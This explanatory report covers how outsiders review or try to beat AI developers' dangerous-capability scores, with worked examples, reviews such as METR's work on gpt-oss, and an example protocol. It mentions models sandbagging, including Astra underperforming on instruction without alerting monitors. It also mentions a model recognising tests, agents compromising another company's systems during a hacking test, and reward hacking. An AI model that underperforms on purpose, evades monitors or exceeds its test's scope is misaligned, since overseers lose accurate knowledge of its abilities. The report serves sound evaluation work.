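# Outside attempts to beat AI developers' reported dangerous-capability scores

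## What a dangerous-capability score claims and why outsiders try to beat it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer system or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release and publish the results, or give them to a regulator, as evidence about which safeguards a model needs. A low score is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get a high one. Outsiders can rarely see how hard it tried, so some try to get a higher score from the same model. These outsiders include evaluation nonprofits, government institutes, paid contractors and members of the public competing for prizes.

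### How a score feeds a release decision

No developer can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a bioweapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of the method. Evaluators pick tasks that should track the dangerous ability and measure how well the model does on them. A task may be a multiple-choice question about laboratory work, or a hacking task that the model has to carry out with real tools. In a human uplift trial, people attempt something difficult with the model's help and the evaluators measure how far they get.

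The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Shah and colleagues place that level where access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model scores well below the threshold, the developer can make an inability argument, which is that the model needs no special protection because it could not do the harm. Developers can't run the full set of tests continuously during training, so they usually set a warning level below the threshold to leave time for building safeguards.

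In 2026, OpenAI changed its plans for its model Astra because of a test result. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did reach the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to the model's development and release, with the most advanced hacking functions open at first only to a small group of testers.

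### Why the score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. Much of this work goes into the harness (also called scaffolding), the software that gives the model tools, memory, retries and instructions. The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that evaluators allow for each task.

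Suppose evaluators test the same model in two setups on one task, writing a working exploit for a known flaw in a small server program. The first setup gives the model a bare command line and a single try, and it succeeds in 10% of runs. The second adds a debugger and a file for notes, which raises the success rate to 30% per try, and allows ten tries. Evaluators report the effect of retries as pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k independent tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance of success is therefore 0.10 in the first setup and 1 − 0.7^10, or about 0.97, in the second. Ten tries in the first setup would give about 0.65.

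Which of these scores matters depends on the misuse in question. An attacker can tell at once whether an exploit works, and a failed try may cost a few dollars of computing, so the ten tries allowed by pass@10 are a modest number. A novice who gets ten different answers to a laboratory question may be unable to tell which is right, so a single-try score is more accurate in that case.

Real evaluations show gaps of similar size. Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million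 tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. Google's Project Naptime raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with tools and better prompting. The effect also appears in newer models. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, quotes the organisation ARC Prize as scoring Astra at 63% on a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, and at 99% with a different harness.

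A dangerous-capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails to write an exploit might succeed with a different harness or a larger budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, calls the company's own evaluations a lower bound and acknowledges that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability. The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Astra scored 100% on a public exploit-writing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently before relying on the result.

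Refusals can hide ability too. Developers train released models to refuse dangerous requests, and tests count each refusal as a failure. On one 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% against OpenAI's alarm level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That test was one of four that OpenAI used to decide whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat, and the correction raised the number on which Astra passed the alarm level from two to three. The correction is crude, since the model would surely have got some of the refused questions wrong. A cleaner method is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer trains to answer every request. OpenAI did this for its harder tests of biological design, and the helpful-only version did not always score higher. In predicting how mutations alter a protein,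 it scored 0.35, against 0.40 for the ordinary version and an alarm level of 0.60.

A model may also sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tried to provoke this by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found clear signs that it treated the situation as a test in 52% of these runs and none of the comparison runs, which makes the correct answers harder to interpret. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on instruction without alerting the company's monitors.

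### Why a low number is convenient

On an ordinary mathematics or coding benchmark, a developer wants the highest score it can honestly report, and its engineers tune prompts and tools to get it. On a dangerous-capability test, a high score can bring restrictions and safeguards that slow the developer's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security work that caused "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring that used roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity it covered. Part of this was a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents had compromised another company's systems during a hacking test, but Astra's scores also led to extra restrictions.

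*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on these tests. Neglect is a likelier cause of low scores. A team with a release date and a comfortably low score has little reason to spend another month building a better harness. Flaws such as a missing tool, a run that stops too early, or an answer in the wrong format tend to lower the score, so the published figure can be too low even if nobody at the company acts in bad faith.

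Developers sometimes have reason to report high scores. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating itself, and a developer can sell skill at finding security flaws to defenders. Still, outsiders have grounds for wanting more than a company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to the poor record of companies in other industries "checking their own homework". Stein-Perlman also reports that Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its own Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, while the evaluation nonprofit METR got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap reflects differences in both effort and setup, and the published information is not enough to separate them.

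The best evidence that developers report honestly comes from ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, compared developers' advertised scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, with the scores from its own runs. It compared eight models released between 2023 and 2025, each the best it had tested from a different developer.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
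|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Every gap is under three points, and none is statistically significant. (Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used an outside figure that the company endorsed.) Because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, the test could reliably detect only inflation of roughly four to six points or more. Larger gaps do occur. The advertised score for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 was 65%, but Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed this to different evaluation settings but could not say which, because those who report scores often leave out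 the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

So developers do not seem to exaggerate their GPQA scores, but this is weak evidence about dangerous-capability tests. Epoch was looking for inflated scores, whereas the worry with dangerous-capability tests is that scores are too low. A multiple-choice question also leaves little room for a harness to help, while a hacking task may run for hours, with tools and many chances to recover from a mistake. Most importantly, agreement between two runs shows only that the developer reported what it measured. If both sides used light prompting and a single answer per question, both would miss any ability that needs more than that, and their scores would still match.

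### Reading the record or making a fresh attempt

An outsider who doubts a reported score can examine how the developer got it or try to get a higher one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, made much the same distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025). It used "confirmation" for outside checks on the developer's own work and "robustness" for tests using the outsiders' own methods.

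Confirmation comes in three forms. Replication means re-running the developer's test as described to see whether it gives the same number. It catches faulty scoring and results that depend on incidental wording, and the Forum recommends it most for results close to a threshold. A faithful replication also copies the developer's harness and budget, so it will reproduce an under-elicited score. A methodology review examines the test's design without running anything. Reviewers might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real attack skill or only puzzle-solving, or whether the scoring makes sense. They can spot a method that will systematically understate ability, but not errors that appear only when the test runs. METR's review of OpenAI's tests on its gpt-oss models was broadly this kind of check.

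In a holistic review, reviewers follow the argument from the results to the decision to release. One flaw the Forum tells them to look for is "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence", as in reading a low score as proof of inability. When outside reviewers examined a DeepMind argument that its models were incapable of scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative), they found important gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) attributes these gaps to the state of the field as a whole rather than to DeepMind in particular. Reviewers in such cases have only documents to go on, which describe what the developer meant to do.

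A robustness assessment leaves the choice of method to the outsiders. The closest type to an outside attempt is what the Forum calls open-ended assessment, in which outsiders bring their own tasks and techniques, although an outside attempt may also keep the developer's tasks and change only the harness or the budget. The Forum lists adversarial testing under the same heading, but those testers try to get past a model's safeguards rather than measure what it could do without them. Fresh attempts are slow and costly, and the Forum warns that few people are skilled in elicitation and also know a field such as virology. The Forum also assumes that developers decide when to call in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, found that this was still largely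 true in late 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies.

### How much effort is enough

Anyone reading the record has to judge whether the developer did enough, and anyone making a new attempt has to decide when to stop. Shah and colleagues propose that evaluators look for the abilities a model would show with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. But they say there is always some further way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no natural stopping point. A cautious developer could put in more quality-weighted effort than any attacker would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go to other safety work. They conclude that how much elicitation is appropriate "remains an open question".

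Later proposals mostly try to define the attacker more precisely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators decide in advance, and publicly register, how much elicitation corresponds to each level of attacker skill. It also recommends giving the model hints on steps that such an attacker could manage alone, so that the model does not fail where the attacker would need no help. Some companies already accept that elicitation should match the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 75% on this criterion because it tied elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. The policy lost points for not saying what those resources were or how much computing power would go into further training.

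OpenAI warns in its playbook that too large a budget can also make a danger look more likely or more severe than it is. An outside team that beats a developer's score after spending a hundred times as much has shown that the model has the ability, but whether the developer should have found it depends on who else could spend that much.

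## Reviewing the developer's record of how the score was obtained

Before trying to beat a score, an outsider can ask to see how the developer got it. Every run of an evaluation leaves a transcript, a log of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what came back. A model may fail a run because it didn't understand the problem, or because it understood the problem but typed a command in the wrong format. Both failures count the same in the reported score, but only the first kind gives much reassurance about misuse.

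In its 2024 example guidelines for elicitation, METR proposed that a third party could check a developer's work by reading transcripts. METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without evaluators having to make all of those improvements themselves. Under the guidelines, evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at what still goes wrong, and treat each failure according to how easily someone else could fix it. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

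### What to ask the developer for

The reviewer should start with the protocol: the tasks, the scoring rules, which tasks the developer used for tuning and which it kept for the final score, and what result would have counted as dangerous. The reviewer should then check the harness. METR expects, at minimum, that the model can reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the developer has several versions of the model or harness, METR expects it to use the best performer or explain why it tried only some of them. The developer should report the budget with a plot of score against tokens or tries, because a score that is still rising at the limit was held down by the limit. The transcripts should cover the final tasks and come from the model that the published score describes.

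Developers often leave basic points unclear. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the bare language model or also its harness, memory and tools, and they had little contact with the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all, which gives some idea of how much work a careful reading takes.

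The Frontier Model Forum advises holding a methodology review early, while the developer can still change the design. A thorough reviewer also needs access after the final runs, to read the final transcripts.

### Sorting the failed runs

METR sorts failures into three groups. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small amount of training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it on almost any set of tasks. Examples are a refusal, a prompt that cuts off half the instructions, and a model that submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. A tradeoff is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may hurt performance on others. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes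 on other tasks.

Evaluators have to deal with every spurious failure, even on the final tasks. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. They should try to fix real failures during development, but any that remain in the final runs count as failures. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 20 final runs at writing exploits, and the developer reports a score of 30%, below the alarm level of 50%. The reviewer reads the 14 failures and finds three refusals, two commands in the wrong format, three tradeoffs and six real failures. Counting the five spurious failures (the refusals and misformatted commands) as successes gives 11 out of 20, or 55%, which is over the alarm level. Counting the tradeoffs as well gives 70%. Both figures are generous, since the model might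 have failed some of those runs for another reason, and rerunning the tasks after a fix would give a better estimate. But the reviewer has found, without running anything, that the 30% score isn't enough to show that the model is below the alarm level.

Telling the groups apart takes judgment. METR suggests that a behavioural failure is spurious if it recurs, it mostly errs in the same direction, and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. For example, always assuming that tasks are easier than they are is a bad habit that training could remove, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the cost of its plans is probably just bad at estimating costs.

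### Checking where the developer made its fixes

If evaluators tune a harness on the same tasks that produce the final score, they can build in tricks that work only on those tasks, which makes the score too high. METR therefore has them work on a development set first. They run the final tasks only after dealing with every spurious failure and addressing all other major types of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing.

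For each final run counted as a failure, the reviewer should find a short summary of what went wrong and an acceptable reason for leaving it unfixed. The reason might be that the problem never came up in development, that the evaluators tried to fix it then and couldn't, that a fix for a tradeoff did not carry over to the new tasks, or that the problem remained after they had dealt with the five biggest ones. It is not acceptable for the evaluators to have seen the problem in development and ignored it while also leaving a more common problem unfixed.

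Developers who want a low score can also cheat by rerunning or discarding runs that went too well. METR says that reruns for spurious failures should not lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. It is equally wary of evaluators who dismiss a success as a fluke, so it lets them alter and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug or if new human trials show that the task has become much easier.

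Some warning signs are visible in the scores alone. A model that fails even fairly easy tasks was probably poorly elicited. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on the same ten-point task suggest a crashing tool or an ambiguous instruction. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the final ones, the harness may fit the development tasks so closely that it lowers performance on others. METR recommends trying a less specialised version in that case.

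### Whether the conclusion follows

A developer can run its tests well and still draw the wrong conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and dangerously, before automating all of it. In addition, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

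METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. This included its own evaluation results and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field. METR found the flaw by reading, but it took tests and experience with the model to show that the risk was low.

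Reviewers sometimes need only a counterexample to challenge a developer's reasoning. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so. The outside reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and involved no stealth.

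### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI could not recall the model, and attackers could train it further, so testing only the released version would have been a poor measure of the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated such attackers by training the model not to refuse and then training it further in biology and hacking, a process called malicious fine-tuning. On almost every test the resulting models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its policy.

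OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. Brundage and colleagues cite this as a step beyond assessing only the model. In October 2025, METR reported that it had received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts, and had met with OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on which the company had first tried the method. METR lists none from gpt-oss. It could therefore judge the method, but it could not do the run-by-run check described in its own guidelines on the scores that supported the release.

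OpenAI also set the limits of the review. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The older o3 had beaten the human experts on every one of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which therefore looked like the one keeping a model below High. METR asked for more checks on it and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overstated performance, reran all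 the models, and added practice protocols with errors inserted by o3. The retrained model still scored below the experts. The review was probably most useful in directing extra elicitation to the test where a higher score would have mattered most.

By OpenAI's count it adopted nine of METR's recommendations. METR's own table adds up to eight, plus one that OpenAI partly addressed:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
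|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The partly addressed item was a high-urgency request from METR for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore confirm that OpenAI had improved its tests, but not that the results fell on the safe side of thresholds set in advance.

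OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 high-urgency ones. These totals don't fit METR's count of 17 recommendations, six of them high-urgency, which would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations but six high-urgency ones. OpenAI and METR must therefore have counted or labelled some items differently. The model card also lists the three high-urgency recommendations that OpenAI turned down. One was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, in which the model produces several candidates and picks the best, to every test. OpenAI had tried this on some hacking tests and expected little gain on the rest.

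METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, as OpenAI's contracts with evaluators generally require. METR says this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI had METR remove one passage, which compared what the published paper and an earlier draft said about the thresholds.

The published paper allows a partial check against METR's guidelines. Wallace and colleagues kept development and final tasks apart. They trained the hacking model on 264 easier challenges, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final score. The model's failures are more troubling. It misunderstood the time limits on its tools, waited on slow commands, made formatting errors when calling tools, gave up early and guessed. Most of these resemble METR's examples of spurious failures, which evaluators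 are supposed to fix or count as successes. OpenAI called them failures of general ability as an agent and argued that hacking practice was unlikely to fix them in a model that had already had extensive training of that kind. OpenAI may be right, because METR's definition depends on a fix being easy, and OpenAI had tried several approaches, none of which gained more than four percentage points. Someone would have to read the gpt-oss transcripts to settle the question.

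### Could outsiders have repeated the work?

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argued that estimating the worst case required large-scale fine-tuning, which takes infrastructure and expertise that few have outside the major AI companies. It chose to have outside groups review its method because they would probably have learned little about worst cases by trying the fine-tuning themselves.

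This argument has some merit. OpenAI used its own best training methods, and a group with a weaker set-up would probably have got a lower score. Since these scores are lower bounds, a second, lower score adds almost nothing. Reviewers who know what a good evaluation looks like can instead improve the stronger attempt, as METR did with ProtocolQA.

But the attacker whom Wallace and colleagues tried to imitate is also an outsider. They assumed someone with strong training infrastructure, expertise in machine learning and a budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. If such attackers exist, then an evaluation group could in principle match them if it had enough money and time. OpenAI's claim that the infrastructure is rare is consistent with this, because a few capable attackers are enough to cause a disaster. The argument explains why no outside group was ready in the summer of 2025, but it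 doesn't show that none could be.

The argument also combines two separate jobs, training the model and getting the most out of it afterwards. OpenAI could have done the expensive training and then let outsiders try better harnesses on the result. Wallace and colleagues list several things they might have missed, including harnesses that divide work among several copies of a model, specialised hacking software, and combinations of different models. None of these requires a large training cluster. OpenAI did something close to this in biology, where SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model with its own benchmarks and red-teaming. SecureBio found the model generally better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight competitor, but less reliable than o3. OpenAI reported no comparable outside test of the hacking model.

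### What the public can check

Most readers have no nondisclosure agreement with the developer, so they see only what it publishes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available.

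None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or said concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion. All three failed seven of the 23 criteria. At least one report fully met eight, and the other eight got partial credit at best. Results for individual tests were worse. OpenAI met or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, and DeepMind's highest count on any test was 5 of 19.

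Details that look minor can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question, the same as the earlier o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, then used its harder recommended format, in which the model has to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But the easier format hid the improvement, and readers couldn't have known that from the report alone.

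Three reports from one season are a small sample. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing, and they acknowledge that other people might score the reports differently. Companies may have good reasons to withhold elicitation details, which could help attackers or competitors. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues accept the omission if the developer has shown the details to an independent party that publicly vouches for them. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the public relying on the reviewer's competence.

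Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing the companies' safety claims, had made a harsher case in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, mainly criticising the companies' reasoning. OpenAI said that o3 fell short of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, yet o3 matched or beat human experts on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI never explained why these results were reassuring. Its case on hacking rested partly on its models not doing well enough on professional-level challenges. But Deep Research, another OpenAI system, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would be too high. METR later gave a likely answer on biology in its review, that o3 had not beaten the experts on ProtocolQA, but the public could not have confirmed this.

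He also argued that companies under-elicit their models, though he called his examples "cherry-picked" because the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. In the starkest example, Meta ran a set of hacking tests, got low scores and concluded that its models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Other researchers reran the tests, letting the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In its next version of the tests, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but kept the same method.

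No company seems to have answered the critique directly, and no comment under the post is identified as a company's reply. The nearest thing to a defence is an earlier statement by Anthropic, which attributed the gap between its RE-Bench scores and METR's to "internal infrastructural differences" and said it aimed to reduce them. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation, but he admitted that he had not looked into how METR reported its results. One commenter objected that under-elicitation matters less than Stein-Perlman thought, because existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so even a high score is weak evidence of real danger. If that is right, companies have reason to set their alarm levels high, but their low scores are also less informative than they seem.

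Reporting has improved since. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a later Anthropic report described the harness, the use of helpful-only models and the human and model baselines for its biology tests. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, and OpenAI with strong external testing. Stein-Perlman's examples therefore shouldn't be taken to describe the companies' current practice. The institute's praise is still an outsider's judgment, and it doesn't measure how much further anyone could have pushed the scores.

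### Which check finds which fault

Reviewers and outside teams find different things, and several faults are visible to only one of them.

| Fault | Reading the record | Making a new attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness | Shows what is missing, but not how many points it cost | Finds and measures it, if the outsiders build a better harness |
| Small budget | Finds it if the developer shares its limits and a plot of scores | Finds it if the outsiders can afford to spend more |
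| Coding bug | Finds it only with transcripts or code | Often avoids it, but may not locate it |
| Unread refusals | Finds them quickly with transcripts | Finds them only with a model that doesn't refuse |
| Bad reasoning | Finds it | Usually misses it |
| Withheld method | Finds it only if the developer grants confidential access | Doesn't need the method, but can't explain a gap |

The Meta case shows why a weak harness calls for a new attempt. Readers could see from the description that the models had no tools, and experienced ones would have distrusted the scores, but only a rerun could show whether tools would add two points or ninety-five. The effect of a larger budget is easier to judge from the written record. Wallace and colleagues plotted success against the number of tries and estimated that their hacking model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional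 ones. They thought this might be practical for a rich attacker searching public code in private, but would deter one trying to stay hidden on a live system. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve well beyond the 16 runs per challenge that OpenAI reported, but readers can dispute it without paying for new runs.

If a bug in the harness cuts off half of the instructions, reviewers will see it in the transcripts but not in the design documents. A replication that reuses the developer's code will repeat the bug, but one built from the written description may expose it. A team that writes an entirely new harness may never learn that the bug existed.

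When a model refuses to answer, outside testers' access to it matters more than their skill. The ordinary gpt-oss model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the version trained not to refuse beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Anyone reading the transcripts would notice the refusals immediately. An outside team testing a closed model with its refusals intact might also record a zero.

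A new attempt is least useful when the flaw is in the developer's reasoning. METR could not have found Anthropic's miscounted survey answer by testing Claude. If a developer has never said which score would be dangerous, an outsider who beats the reported score by ten points can't show that the model has reached a dangerous level. If the developer withholds its method, an outside team can still get a higher score but can't explain the gap, as with METR's result on RE-Bench.

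### What a clean review leaves unproved

A developer can pass all of these checks and still have missed a much higher score, partly because of how METR defines real failures. They include failures caused by inadequate tools, where the right tools would take a lot of work to build or identify. A reviewer who agrees that a failure is real has therefore agreed only that it had no obvious fix, and someone with another month and a better idea might still find one.

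At the end of an evaluation, METR asks the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that they don't think another team is likely to do much better. METR concedes in a footnote that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. The declaration doesn't rule this out, because the evaluators vouch only that no known approach would predictably work.

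A clean review is reassuring only to the extent that the same reviewers would have caught a careless evaluation. METR suggests one way to test the evaluation itself, using a "password-locked" model, which is trained to act less capable than it is unless it sees a password. If evaluators run their whole procedure on such a model without the password and still get its full score, the procedure can bring out hidden ability. METR did not make this test a requirement. To support the declaration that nobody is likely to do much better, it recommends the more direct test of having another team try.

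## Setting the terms of an outside attempt

A developer whose score an outside team has beaten can object that the team tested a different version of the model, spent unrealistic sums or miscounted its successes. An outside team that fails can blame a short deadline or a model that kept refusing. The two sides can prevent most of these disputes by agreeing on written terms before anyone runs a test.

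### Which claim to test

The team has to decide what a higher score would prove. In its playbook, OpenAI separates claims about ability under strong elicitation from controlled comparisons. To support a claim about ability, evaluators use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and explain why that setup fairly represents such a user. To support a comparison, they keep the tasks, scoring, budget and usually the harness the same, so that any difference in scores comes from the systems themselves. METR's time-horizon estimates, which measure how long a task a model can complete, are comparisons of this kind. When METR moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated the models instead of mixing old and new results.

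A team that tries to beat a reported score is usually making a claim about the model's ability. If it builds a better harness and also multiplies the budget by ten, nobody can tell which change raised the score. The team can separate the two effects by running three setups: the developer's harness at the developer's budget, its own harness at the developer's budget, and its own harness at a larger budget. The difference between the first two scores shows the effect of the harness, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the larger budget.

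### What to fix in advance

The protocol should name the exact model version, because developers often keep training a model until shortly before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one people eventually use. The protocol should also record how much reasoning the model may do before it answers and which safeguards are on.

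Using the developer's own tasks makes the scores directly comparable, but any flaws in those tasks carry over. New tasks avoid the risk that answers have leaked into the training data. But a higher score on new tasks might only mean that they are easier, so a team that writes its own tasks also has to run the developer's setup on them. The two sides should also agree on how to score refusals, broken tasks and reward hacking (getting credit through a flaw in the task or scorer instead of doing the work).

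Some of the tasks should be held out, meaning that the team doesn't see them until it has finished tuning its harness. If the developer's tasks are already public, the team will need to write new ones for the final score.

The budget depends on which attacker the team is imitating. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers. The Code gives no figures for those abilities, but its rules on protecting models from theft describe an attacker with roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An evaluation team could borrow that description, but a team of four with a month could not match it, and should choose a weaker attacker and say so.

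OpenAI recommends reporting the success rate along with the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one try divided by the chance that it works. A low success rate can still be dangerous. If a try costs $10 and has a 5% chance of working, a working exploit costs $200 on average.

### An example protocol

Suppose a developer reports that its model wrote working exploits for 24 of 80 known software flaws, or 30%, and says it would be alarmed by a score of 50%.

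| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Main question | Can the model reach 50% with the effort of the attacker described below? |
| Second question | Does a better harness raise the score at the developer's budget? |
| Attacker | Four skilled criminals who prepare for a month, attack many targets and spend up to $100 on each |
| Model | The helpful-only version that produced the reported score, at its highest reasoning setting, with filters off |
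| Tuning tasks | The developer's 40 development tasks |
| Held-out tasks | The developer's 80 final tasks, which a neutral third party releases once the team has frozen its harness |
| Scorer | The exploit must open a protected file on a machine in an isolated network. Two people read every success, and reward hacking counts as failure |
| Setup A | Developer's harness, one try per task, 2 million tokens ($10) |
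| Setup B | Team's harness, same budget as A |
| Setup C | Team's harness, up to ten tries per task, 20 million tokens in all ($100) |
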